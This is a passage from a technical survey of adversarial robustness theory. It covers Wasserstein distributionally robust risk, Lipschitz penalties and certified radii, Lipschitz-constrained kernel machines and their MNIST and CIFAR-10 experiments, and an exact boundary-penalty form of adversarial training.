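*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) also proves the equality noted earlier between the adversarial risk and the worst-case expected loss over a ball of order ∞. If a plan moves no mass further than $r$, the loss at any point reached from $x$ is at most the largest loss within $r$ of $x$, so the expected loss cannot exceed the adversarial risk. Conversely, moving each input to the worst point within $r$, or to one that is almost as bad, produces a distribution in the ball whose expected loss is as close to the adversarial risk as desired.

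The argument requires the average of the worst losses to be well defined, which is technically difficult to ensure. Pydi and Jog show that the set of inputs from which an adversary can reach a given region may be too irregular for the standard theory of integration, even if the region itself is not. They resolve this in ordinary $d$-dimensional space and prove the equality there for a class of losses that includes any loss a practitioner would use.

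*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves the equality for continuous costs on any complete separable metric space, and gives a contrived cost for which it fails. The data are spread evenly along the left edge of a unit square, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. Crossing the square costs 102 at constant height, and 101 plus the change in height otherwise. Every crossing therefore costs more than 101, so the adversarial risk at radius 101 is 0. But a transport plan can swap neighbouring segments of the edge as it moves them across, and using shorter segments brings the largest cost as close to 101 as desired. The uniform distribution on the right edge therefore lies in the ball of radius 101, and its expected loss is 1. The equality does hold when the cost is a norm on ordinary space.

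At order ∞, an adversary gains nothing by splitting a data point's mass, which amounts to choosing at random among several changes to the same input. Every part of the mass can move at most a distance $r$, so all of it may as well go to the point within that distance where the loss is highest. Pydi and Jog prove this for losses that take the higher value wherever they jump.

Cranko and colleagues omit Staib and Jegelka's equality from their comparison with earlier results because they consider the ball of order ∞ "a much more exotic object". The balls of order 1 and order ∞ do behave differently. At order 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the robust risk is a concave function of the radius, since the opponent can mix a plan that moves the data a short distance on average with one that moves it further. In the earlier example with all the data at 0 and a threshold at 0.5, the robust risk of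 order 1 is $2r$ until it reaches 1 at $r=0.5$, while the adversarial risk is 0 for every radius below 0.5 and then jumps to 1.

### An adversary with an uneven budget

Theorem 2 of Cranko and colleagues places another adversary between these two. This adversary changes inputs one at a time, but only its average allowance is limited. It chooses an allowance $g(x)\ge0$ for each input, with $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]\le r$, and moves $x$ by at most $g(x)$. For every measurable loss and every data distribution,

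$$\sup_{g\ge0,\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[g]\le r}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le g(x)}f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\le\;\sup_{\nu:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f].$$

The inequality holds because any set of changes within these allowances is a transport plan with an average distance of at most $r$. By the theorem, equality holds if $f$ is continuous and $\mu$ has compact support and no atoms (no single point has positive probability).

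The ordinary adversary corresponds to the choice $g(x)=r$ for every input. Together with the Lipschitz bound, this gives a chain:

$$\text{adversarial risk}\le\text{uneven-budget risk}\le\text{distributionally robust risk}\le\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(f).$$

For example, let $f(x)=\min(|x|,1)$, with half the data at 0 and half at 3. The ordinary risk is 0.5. At $r=0.25$, the ordinary adversary raises the loss at 0 to 0.25, for a risk of $0.125+0.5=0.625$. It can't raise the loss at 3, which is already at its maximum. The adversary with an uneven budget leaves the inputs at 3 in place and moves those at 0 by 0.5, which raises the risk to $0.25+0.5=0.75$. The regularised risk is also $0.5+0.25=0.75$, so the distributionally robust risk must be 0.75.

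| Radius | Adversarial risk | Uneven-budget risk | Distributionally robust risk | Regularised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

At the two smaller radii, the Lipschitz penalty is exact for the distributional opponent but overstates the adversarial risk. Whether this matters depends on the threat. An attacker who must keep every change to an image imperceptible cannot change one image less in order to change another visibly, so a penalty that guards against this pooling may reduce accuracy for unnecessary protection.

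### Why equality can fail on a training sample

The adversary must move each data point as a whole, but the assumption that $\mu$ has no atoms compensates for this. The proof of transport duality in Gao and Kleywegt's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* constructs a nearly worst-case distribution by moving a fixed share of the mass at every input by one rule and the rest by another. If $\mu$ has no atoms, the adversary can imitate this by cutting the input space into very thin strips and applying the two rules in alternate strips, with widths in proportion to the shares.

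Equality can fail for a training sample, because it consists entirely of atoms. Cranko and colleagues claim that training samples meet the condition too, since any finite set is compact, but compactness is not enough. In the earlier hinge-loss example, with a single point of margin 2, $w=(3,4)$ and $r=0.1$, the average allowance is that point's allowance, so the uneven-budget risk equals the adversarial risk, which is 0. The distributionally robust risk is 0.5.

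Their proof for atomless data also has a gap, because it assumes that some distribution attains the worst case. If we spread the single point evenly over a tiny disc, the condition holds, but no distribution attains the worst case for the hinge loss. The conclusion still holds, because the argument with strips needs only distributions that come close to the worst case.

For a large sample the error is often small. Suppose that $n$ data points lie at almost the same place, each with margin 2. The best strategy is to spend the whole budget on moving one of them a distance of $0.1n$, which gives an average loss of $0.5-1/n$ for $n\ge2$. This is 0.4 with ten points and 0.49 with a hundred. Staib and Jegelka adapt a result of Gao and Kleywegt to show that the error is at most $LD/n$ in general, because the worst case needs to split at most one data point. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of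 the loss and $D$ is the furthest that a point can move. For images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, $D$ is 28 in the Euclidean norm. With $L=10$ and 54,000 training images, the error is at most about 0.005.

Gao and Kleywegt prove that the equality is exact even for a finite sample when the loss is concave and the set of inputs is convex. If a plan splits a point between two places, the adversary can instead send the whole point to their average. The loss there is at least the average of the two losses, and the distance is at most the average of the two distances. The hinge loss is convex, so splitting a point can give a higher loss than moving it whole. The equality is also exact for linear regression with squared error, at orders from 2 to ∞, by a formula of Stefansson and colleagues.

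### Attacks and training with a shared budget

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, work out how an attacker should divide a small budget. Let $s(x)$ be the steepest slope of the loss at $x$, which is the dual norm of its gradient. In a ball of order $p>1$, with $1/p+1/q=1$, a nearly optimal attack moves $x$ a distance of

$$r\left(\frac{s(x)}{S}\right)^{q-1},\qquad S=\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[s^q]\big)^{1/q},$$

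and raises the expected loss by about $rS$. Suppose that there are two data points with slopes 1 and 3, that $r=0.1$, and that the slopes stay constant over the distances involved.

| Order | Distance moved by the point with slope 1 | Distance moved by the point with slope 3 | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The last row follows from a direct calculation, since at order 1 the attacker concentrates the entire perturbation where the loss is steepest. With a Lipschitz constant of 3, the Lipschitz penalty is also 0.3.

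An attacker who wants wrong answers instead of a high loss should leave unchanged the images that the network already gets wrong, and make only small changes to images near the decision boundary. Bai and colleagues found that the usual attack objectives do poorly under a shared budget, so they use one that is constant on wrongly classified images. They also point out that earlier papers trained networks against distributional attacks but tested them only against attacks with a fixed limit per image.

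Training against the stronger opponent does not necessarily protect better against the weaker one. Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST with a separate allowance for each image, which started at 0.1 and changed during training. As the order rose from 2 to 7, the allowances concentrated around 0.1, as the theory predicts. On test images under a multi-step attack with a fixed limit, these networks made fewer errors than networks trained without an adversary, but more than networks given ordinary multi-step adversarial training. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not find the true worst case, or that protecting against the stronger opponent may increase the loss under fixed-limit attacks. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes a newer method that sets the budget for each batch of training images in proportion to how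 steep the loss is on that batch.

### A simulation with random kernel classifiers

To find out how loose the whole chain is, Cranko and colleagues compared its two ends for 100 random classifiers. Each classifier is a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on MNIST images, with random weights between −2 and 2 and a width equal to the median distance between images. They estimated the adversarial risk with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the loss and pulls it back within the allowed distance, here 3 in the Euclidean norm or 0.3 in the maximum norm. They estimated the Lipschitz constant by searching numerically for the steepest slope.

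When they plotted the regularised risk against the adversarial risk, the points lay close to the diagonal, and they concluded that the bounds are "tight in practice". No step in the chain can be negative, so a small total gap means that every step is small. This evidence is useful because Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for Gaussian kernel classifiers.

Both estimates are imperfect. Projected gradient descent may miss the worst change, which makes the gap look larger than it is, and the search may miss the steepest slope, which makes it look smaller.

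A more serious limitation is that Cranko and colleagues did not train these classifiers. Nothing makes a classifier with random weights flat near the data and steep elsewhere. The bumps are also very wide, since two MNIST images are typically about 10 apart in the Euclidean norm. Over a distance of 3, a sum of such bumps bends little and has a similar slope near most images, so the Lipschitz bound is nearly exact. Training with the hinge or logistic loss moves most examples to the flat part of the loss, where a small change to the input barely increases the loss, but the penalty still depends on the steepest slope anywhere. The simulation therefore cannot show that the regularised risk is close to the adversarial risk for a classifier used in practice.

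### A guarantee for a single input

Every quantity in the chain is an average over the data, so a small value does not rule out that an adversary can change the answer on a particular input. A bound on the slope of the score gives a guarantee of that kind. Suppose that a classifier outputs the sign of a score $v(x)$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, and that $v(x)>0$. Then for any altered input $x'$,

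$$v(x')\ge v(x)-L\,\|x'-x\|,$$

which is positive as long as $\|x'-x\|<v(x)/L$. The number $v(x)/L$ is the certified radius of the input. For negative scores, the same holds with $|v(x)|/L$.

The linear score $3x_1+4x_2$ equals 1 at the point $(0.2,0.1)$. The certified radius there is $1/5=0.2$ in the Euclidean norm and $1/7\approx0.143$ in the maximum norm. This agrees with the earlier example, where a change of size 0.15 could flip the output in the maximum norm but not in the Euclidean norm. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

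For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true distance to the boundary. Adding the wave $0.01\sin(10{,}000x_1)$ to this score raises its Euclidean Lipschitz constant to about 103, and the certified radius falls to about 0.01. The wave changes the score by at most 0.01, so the true distance is still at least 0.195.

With several classes, the margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm, the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt2\,L$. If the top two scores are 9 and 4 and $L=10$, dividing the margin by this constant gives a certified radius of $5/14.1\approx0.35$.

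Bai and colleagues credit Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) and Weng and colleagues (2018) with Lipschitz-based bounds on the distortion that an image can withstand. They add that such bounds have no immediate connection to adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. But one can get a lower bound on this share by counting. Suppose that a classifier is right on four inputs, whose certified radii are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. An adversary who can move each input by 0.25 can flip at most two of them, so the accuracy is at least 50 per cent. A distributional adversary who can move the inputs by 0.25 on average can move them by a total of 1. It can flip at most the three inputs with the smallest radii, which takes 0.8 of that total, and a fifth of the mass of the last one with the remaining 0.2. The accuracy is then at least 20 per cent.

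Margins can give much better guarantees than the average loss. Suppose a classifier has Lipschitz constant 5, and 90 per cent of the data have margin 1 and the rest margin −1. The average hinge loss is 0.2, and at $r=0.1$ the regularised risk is 0.7. A wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the regularised risk implies only that the error rate under attack is at most 70 per cent. But the inputs with margin 1 have a certified radius of 0.2, so no change of size 0.1 can alter their predicted class, and the error rate under attack stays at 10 per cent.

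The two guarantees also differ for new inputs. If $\mu$ is the training sample, the chain limits the adversarial risk on that sample. To cover new data, Staib and Jegelka enlarge the ball. If the true distribution lies within $r_1$ of the sample, training against a radius of $r_1+r_2$ also limits the adversarial risk on the true distribution for attacks of size $r_2$. With many input dimensions, $r_1$ can be so large that the bound is of little use. The certified radius needs no assumption about where an input comes from, and anyone who knows $L$ can compute it for each new input. It guarantees that the answer will not change, but the answer may be wrong.

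## Kernel machines with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz penalty is useful only if one can compute the Lipschitz constant or bound it from above. Exact computation is NP-hard for neural networks. Kernel machines are easier to handle because the predictor $v(x)=\sum_a c_a k(x_a,x)$ and its gradient at any input are linear in the coefficients $c_a$, so an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is a convex constraint on the coefficients. Cranko and colleagues train kernel classifiers under such a constraint, $\mathrm{lip}(v)\le L$. Penalising $\mathrm{lip}(v)$ with a suitable weight would have the same effect. The hinge and logistic losses are 1-Lipschitz in the score, so the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input is also at most $L$.

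### Why the Gaussian kernel is universal

Micchelli and colleagues study universality through a kernel's features, which are functions whose products add up to the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel with one input, expanding the exponential as a power series gives

$$k(x,x')=\sum_{n\ge0}\phi_n(x)\,\phi_n(x'),\qquad \phi_n(x)=\frac{x^n}{\sigma^n\sqrt{n!}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

A finite sum of features is a polynomial times the bump $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. For any continuous target $h$ on a bounded interval, Weierstrass's theorem gives a polynomial within the tolerance of $h(x)\,e^{x^2/2\sigma^2}$. Multiplying this polynomial by the bump approximates $h$ within the same tolerance, because the bump never exceeds 1. The same argument works for several inputs.

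Polynomials can also approximate both a smooth function and its first derivatives. The Gaussian kernel therefore has a property like the one Eckstein proved for networks. On a bounded convex region, functions in the RKHS with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, so the bound rules out only steeper functions.

### The RKHS norm as a bound on the slope

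The simplest way to limit the slope is to limit the RKHS norm. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives the short proof. By the reproducing property, $v(x)-v(x')$ is the inner product of $v$ with the difference between the bumps centred at $x$ and $x'$, so

$$|v(x)-v(x')|\le\|v\|\cdot\|k(\cdot,x)-k(\cdot,x')\|.$$

The second factor is the kernel distance between the inputs. The norm is therefore a Lipschitz constant with respect to the kernel distance for every kernel, as *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) states. For the Gaussian kernel, two inputs at Euclidean distance $t$ have kernel distance $\sqrt{2-2e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}}$, which is at most $t/\sigma$, so $\mathrm{lip}(v)\le\|v\|/\sigma$.

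The Laplacian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma}$, has a sharp peak instead of a rounded one. Its kernel distance is $\sqrt{2-2e^{-t/\sigma}}$, where $t=\|x-x'\|$, which behaves like $\sqrt{2t/\sigma}$ for small $t$. The ratio of this distance to $t$ is unbounded as $t$ shrinks, so the norm does not bound the ordinary Lipschitz constant.

Even for the Gaussian kernel, the bound can be loose. With $\sigma=1$, a sum of a hundred bumps of height 1, so far apart that they hardly overlap, has norm about 10, but its steepest slope is about 0.61, the same as for a single bump. Adding more distant bumps increases the norm without making the function steeper.

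### Checking the slope at sample points

Another approach is to limit the slope at many randomly chosen inputs. Each limit is a convex constraint, but the number of inputs needed can be exponential in the dimension. Cranko and colleagues illustrate this on the unit ball with the function $v(x)=\tfrac12(w\cdot x)^2$, which belongs to the RKHS of a quadratic kernel. Its gradient is $(w\cdot x)\,w$, so its slope reaches its maximum of $\|w\|^2$ only at $x=\pm w/\|w\|$.

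A random point in a high-dimensional ball is usually almost perpendicular to any given direction. The share of the ball where the slope exceeds 90 per cent of its maximum is at most $2\times0.19^{d/2}$. This bound is 0.0005 for 10 inputs and below $10^{-280}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so random checks on such images would in practice never find the steep region.

The same example is easy to solve using the structure of the function. The length of $w$ follows from its components along any $d$ perpendicular directions, which can be constructed from $d$ random points. So 784 points determine the steepest slope exactly, even though none lies near where it occurs. Cranko and colleagues build their method on this idea.

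### A bound from the largest eigenvalue

Suppose that $k(x,x)=1$ and that each partial derivative $\partial_j v$ belongs to the RKHS, as it does for the Gaussian kernel. The reproducing property then gives the slope in direction $j$ as an inner product, $\partial_j v(x)=\langle\partial_j v,\,k(\cdot,x)\rangle$. The bump $k(\cdot,x)$ has norm 1, so the squared slope can only increase if we replace the bump by the worst function $\phi$ of norm 1:

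$$\|\nabla v(x)\|^2=\sum_j\langle\partial_j v,\,k(\cdot,x)\rangle^2\;\le\;\max_{\|\phi\|=1}\sum_j\langle\partial_j v,\phi\rangle^2=\lambda_{\max}(D),\qquad D_{ij}=\langle\partial_i v,\partial_j v\rangle.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(D)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $D$, which has one row and one column per input. The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so the single constraint $\lambda_{\max}(D)\le L^2$ limits the slope everywhere. The constraint is convex in the coefficients because $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(D)}$ is a norm of the list of derivatives, and that list is linear in the coefficients.

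The table compares the two bounds for functions of one input, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| Function | Steepest slope | Norm bound | Eigenvalue bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bump of height 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 bumps of height 1, very far apart | 0.61 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 bumps of height 1, at 0, 1, …, 10 | 1.05 | 5.07 | 1.48 |
| Bumps of height 2.54 at 0 and −2.54 at 1 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 3.59 |

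In the third row, the bumps merge into a plateau. The norm grows with the plateau's length, but the derivative is large only at its ends, so the eigenvalue bound is far tighter. In the fourth row, the norm bound is almost exact and the eigenvalue bound is looser.

Cranko and colleagues argue that the eigenvalue bound tends to be tighter because it uses one relaxation instead of two, and they found it tighter for 100 random kernel functions. But their formula for the norm bound uses $\max(1/\sigma,1)$ where $1/\sigma$ would do. In that comparison, $\sigma$ was the median distance between images, about 10 for MNIST, so the formula makes the norm bound about ten times as large as it needs to be. If they plotted this formula, the comparison exaggerates the eigenvalue bound's advantage for the Gaussian kernel.

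### Sampling one coordinate at a time

Using the constraint requires computing $D$. Many kernels, including the Gaussian, are products of one-dimensional kernels, $k(x,x')=\prod_j k_0(x_j,x_j')$, so differentiating with respect to one coordinate changes only one factor. Cranko and colleagues use this structure to compute the off-diagonal entries of $D$ exactly. For the diagonal entries, they need the inner products $M_{ab}$ between the derivatives of two one-dimensional kernel functions, centred at the $j$th coordinates of examples $a$ and $b$.

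They estimate $M_{ab}$ with the Nyström method, which replaces a function by its projection onto the bumps centred at $n$ sample points. The projection depends only on the function's values at those points. For the derivative of a bump of width 1 centred at 0, the squared norm is 1. One sample point at 1 gives an estimate of 0.37, and two points at 1 and −1 give 0.85. A projection's norm never exceeds that of the original function, so with too few samples the steepness is underestimated and the constraint allows functions steeper than $L$.

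Theorem 3 gives the number of samples needed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a predictor that meets the estimated constraint satisfies $\lambda_{\max}(D)\le L^2+\varepsilon$ if, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,N^2M^2Q^2\log\frac{dN}{\delta}.$$

The other quantities describe the one-dimensional kernel, which can be expanded in eigenfunctions ordered by decreasing eigenvalue. $N$ is the number of eigenfunctions needed to represent the kernel function centred at any point, and its derivative, to accuracy $\varepsilon$. $Q$ bounds the absolute value of these eigenfunctions, and $M$ bounds their inner products with the derivatives. The dimension $d$ appears only inside the logarithm, whereas checking the slope at random points can need exponentially many points.

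By Theorem 4, $N$, $M$ and $Q$ grow at most logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$ for periodic kernels and for the Gaussian kernel. For the Gaussian, the proof truncates the kernel at a fixed distance and repeats it periodically, because the eigenfunctions of the original kernel are not uniformly bounded. This does not affect the predictor if all data lie well inside one period. Whether the same bound holds for non-product kernels is open. These include the inverse kernel, $1/(2-x\cdot x')$, which matters because its RKHS contains certain neural networks.

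The theorem establishes a growth rate, but its constants are too large for practical use. For example, a predictor that averages Gaussian bumps of width 1 with weights between −1 and 1 has norm at most 1, so its squared Lipschitz constant is also at most 1. Even for this predictor, with 784 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the detailed version of the theorem requires more than a billion sample points to guarantee an error of at most 1.

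The Gaussian kernel does not need sampling at all. Cranko and colleagues write that $M_{ab}$ is not equal to the mixed second derivative of $k_0$, but the two are equal for every kernel that depends only on the difference between its inputs. Shifting the centre of such a bump has the opposite effect to shifting the input, so the two derivatives differ only in sign, and the reproducing property turns the inner product into a derivative of the kernel. For the Gaussian,

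$$M_{ab}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(1-\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $s$ is the distance between the two centres. The eigenvalue bounds in the table come from this formula. Both kernels in Theorem 4 depend only on the difference, so for them one can impose the constraint without any sampling error.

### Training with Algorithm 1

Algorithm 1 trains a support vector machine under a limit on the slope, and adds sample points as it goes:

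1. Draw a set of random sample points.
2. Train the classifier under one of three constraints based on these points: a limit on the slope at each point, the eigenvalue bound with a Nyström estimate in all dimensions at once, or the eigenvalue bound with the coordinate-wise estimate.
3. Add a point to the set, either at random or by searching for the input where the current classifier is steepest. The search climbs the slope from ten random starting points.
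4. Stop when the steepest slope found is below $L$, and otherwise return to step 2.

Cranko and colleagues compared these options on 400 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with $L=3$. The eigenvalue constraint needed fewer points than separate limits on the slope, and searching for the steepest input cut the number of points about tenfold. When both were used, the slope ended slightly below 3 because the eigenvalue bound overestimates it.

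Two shortcuts make the experiments differ from the theory. The search in step 3 is local, so the classifier may be steeper than $L$ somewhere the search did not reach. Also, to train on 54,000 images, Cranko and colleagues approximated every bump by a combination of 1,000 bumps at randomly chosen points. The resulting classifiers have 1,000 coefficients per output, and this class is no longer a universal approximator.

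### The 2021 experiments

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The baselines were Parseval networks, which keep every layer's Lipschitz constant near 1. They had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and either ReLU or MaxMin activations. All methods used $L=100$ for attacks in the Euclidean norm and $L=1000$ for attacks in the maximum norm. The attacks took 100 steps of projected gradient descent, with sizes from 1 to 6 in the Euclidean norm and 0.1 to 0.6 in the maximum norm.

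The Gaussian kernel machine was more accurate under attack than both Parseval networks on all three data sets and in both norms. The inverse kernel did only about as well as the ReLU network. The paper plots these accuracies but does not tabulate them.

Cranko and colleagues also checked whether the kernel machine looked robust only because its gradients were of little use to the attacker. Accuracy fell as the attacks grew, ten steps lowered it more than one, and unlimited attacks made it very low. With a Euclidean limit of 8, the attack turned each of ten MNIST images into any chosen class, and the altered images looked like the new class to people. These checks make a gross failure of the attack unlikely. The largest attacks in the maximum norm can be used as a further check, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can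 beat guessing at that size, so higher accuracy would mean the attack had failed.

The CIFAR-10 result provides little evidence of robustness to attacks on photographs. Cranko and colleagues used a trained residual network to turn each photograph into 512 numbers, and the attacker changed these numbers instead of the pixels. Bounding the kernel machine's Lipschitz constant does not bound the residual network's, so a small change to the pixels could change the 512 numbers much more than the tested attacks did.

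### Whether L = 100 certifies anything

A Lipschitz constant can be used to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction, without running any attack. If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant 100, the gap between two scores can shrink by up to about 141 per unit of Euclidean distance. To certify an image against the smallest attack in the experiments, of size 1, the top score must lead by 141, and against the largest it must lead by about 850. The training loss does not encourage leads this large, since it is zero once the correct class leads by 1, which certifies a radius of only 0.007.

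The maximum norm gives a similar result. With a limit of 1,000 on the slope of each score, a lead of 1 certifies robustness to changes of up to 0.0005 per pixel, about an eighth of one grey level. Cranko and colleagues do not report the leads, so larger certified radii are possible. But the evidence for robustness in these experiments is that attacks failed, and there is no guarantee at the tested sizes.

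The kernel widths in these experiments were between 1 and 2. At a width of 2, the kernel value between two typical MNIST images, which are about 10 apart, is roughly 0.000004. The bumps hardly overlap, as in the second row of the table, where both bounds far exceed the true slope. A trained machine may therefore be much flatter than $L$ suggests, but neither bound is tight enough to confirm this.

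### Perturbing the features instead of the input

Training against attacks on the input is difficult for kernel machines, because finding the worst input is not a convex problem. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, replace the opponent with one who may add any function $d$ of norm at most $\delta$ to the bump that represents an input. For squared error, the worst case is

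$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\big(y-\langle v,\,k(\cdot,x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-v(x)|+\delta\|v\|\big)^2.$$

This is the adversarial risk of a linear predictor with the RKHS norm in place of the dual norm, and the proof is the same. It is an upper bound on the loss when the input moves by a kernel distance of at most $\delta$.

For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a kernel distance of 0.1 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.1. The paper's table of equivalent input sizes gives 0.32, because its formula uses $\delta$ where the definition of kernel distance requires $\delta^2$. The bound still holds, but for a smaller set of attacks than the table implies.

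Ribeiro and colleagues train by solving a sequence of kernel ridge regressions. After each one, they give example $i$ the weight $1+\delta\|v\|/|e_i|$, where $e_i$ is its error, so examples with small errors count more. The method needs less tuning than ridge regression. If the noise has size $s$ and the true function has norm $R$, setting $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ gives an error of order $sR/\sqrt n$ and does not require knowing $s$. Ridge regression with a similar default gives an error of order $(s^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$. With $s=0.1$ and $R=10$, these are $1/\sqrt n$ and about $100/\sqrt n$.

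They tested the method on Abalone, a standard regression data set. Each score is the share of variance the predictions explain, and a negative score means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack of 0.1 | Maximum-norm attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, tuned by cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
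| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations in the maximum norm | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

A heavier norm penalty improves robustness here but lowers ordinary accuracy. The last row is suspicious, because training directly against an attack should have helped more against that attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. If so, the input-space training did not find a good solution, and it remains unknown how well a better optimiser would do.

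### Kernel machines against neural networks

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) is a much broader comparison. Most of its kernel machines had no limit on the Lipschitz constant and no adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in per cent under projected gradient attacks in the maximum norm, for a large convolutional network (WideResNet), a small one (LeNet) and kernel ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters and QMNIST contains handwritten digits.

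| Data set | Change per pixel, in grey levels of 255 | WideResNet | LeNet | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 93.6 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 66.3 |
| KMNIST | 0 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| KMNIST | 12 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| KMNIST | 20 | 30.7 | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| QMNIST | 0 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| QMNIST | 12 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| QMNIST | 20 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 89.6 |

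The kernel machine loses accuracy more slowly than the WideResNet as the attack grows. On Fashion-MNIST it overtakes the WideResNet at an attack size of one grey level. On the other two data sets the WideResNet stays ahead up to 12 grey levels, so which model is more robust depends on the size of the attack.

Some kernel machines were more robust than adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST images altered by 40 grey levels, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 28.0 per cent for an adversarially trained LeNet. But Yadav and colleagues had trained that LeNet against changes of only 16 levels, and kernel logistic regression was less accurate than almost all other models on unaltered images. They also trained kernel machines adversarially by penalising the slope at the training examples, which improved robustness further. With ten classes,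 this training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel training and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

Their experiments with kernel settings do not fit the Lipschitz explanation well. Narrower kernels made the classifiers more robust, although the norm bound $\|v\|/\sigma$ becomes weaker as $\sigma$ shrinks. Smoother kernels made them less robust, and the Laplacian kernel, whose norm does not bound the slope, did well. The weight on the norm penalty hardly mattered unless it was large enough to reduce ordinary accuracy. These machines may be flat near the data for reasons that the norm does not capture, or the attacks, developed for neural networks, may work less well on kernel machines.

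Yadav and colleagues list the second possibility as a limitation but think it unlikely. They repeated the tests with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. It did less damage than the ordinary attack, except on classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features, where it exposed hidden gradients. This is weak reassurance about the other models, because the attack used only 16 or 32 random directions per estimate for 784-pixel images, and a better attack might still succeed.

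On harder images the results are mixed. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, a Gaussian kernel machine that learns which input directions matter did best of the six models compared, which included a fully connected network and LeNet. Learning the directions raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 62.6 to 82.5 per cent, but lowered its accuracy under perturbations of 8 grey levels from 34.4 to 21.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the comparison covered only five pairs of classes. The kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by at most 4 points, while LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines in the Euclidean norm and more robust in the maximum norm. Yadav and colleagues do not prove that kernel machines are more robust, and they restrict the comparison to data sets simple enough for kernel machines to compete.

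## Adversarial training over all classifiers as a boundary penalty

Limiting the slope restricts kernel machines and neural networks, which could otherwise approximate any continuous function. The opposite extreme is to allow every classifier, however irregular, and count errors. The Lipschitz-regularised risk gives no bound for this loss because the loss jumps at the decision boundary. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) found an exact penalty for this case, which depends on how much of the data lies close to the decision boundary.

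### The perimeter equality

With two classes, a classifier is a set $A$ of inputs that receive the label +1, and all other inputs receive −1. Let $P_+(S)$ be the probability that an example has the label +1 and an input in $S$, and define $P_-(S)$ in the same way for the label −1. For every measurable set $A$ (one with a well-defined probability) and every $r>0$,

$$\text{adversarial risk}(A)=\text{ordinary risk}(A)+r\,\mathrm{Per}_r(A),$$

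$$\mathrm{Per}_r(A)=\frac1r\Big[P_-\big(x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<r\big)+P_+\big(x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<r\big)\Big],$$

where $A^c$ is the set of inputs outside $A$. The proof is short. If the classifier gets an example wrong, the adversary can leave it alone and the error remains. If the classifier gets it right, the adversary can cause an error exactly when the other region is less than $r$ away. The adversarial risk therefore adds to the ordinary errors all the correctly classified examples in a strip of width $r$ on each side of the boundary.

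For small $r$, the mass of this strip is roughly $r$ times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data along it. Dividing by $r$ gives a kind of perimeter that excludes any part of the boundary in regions without data.

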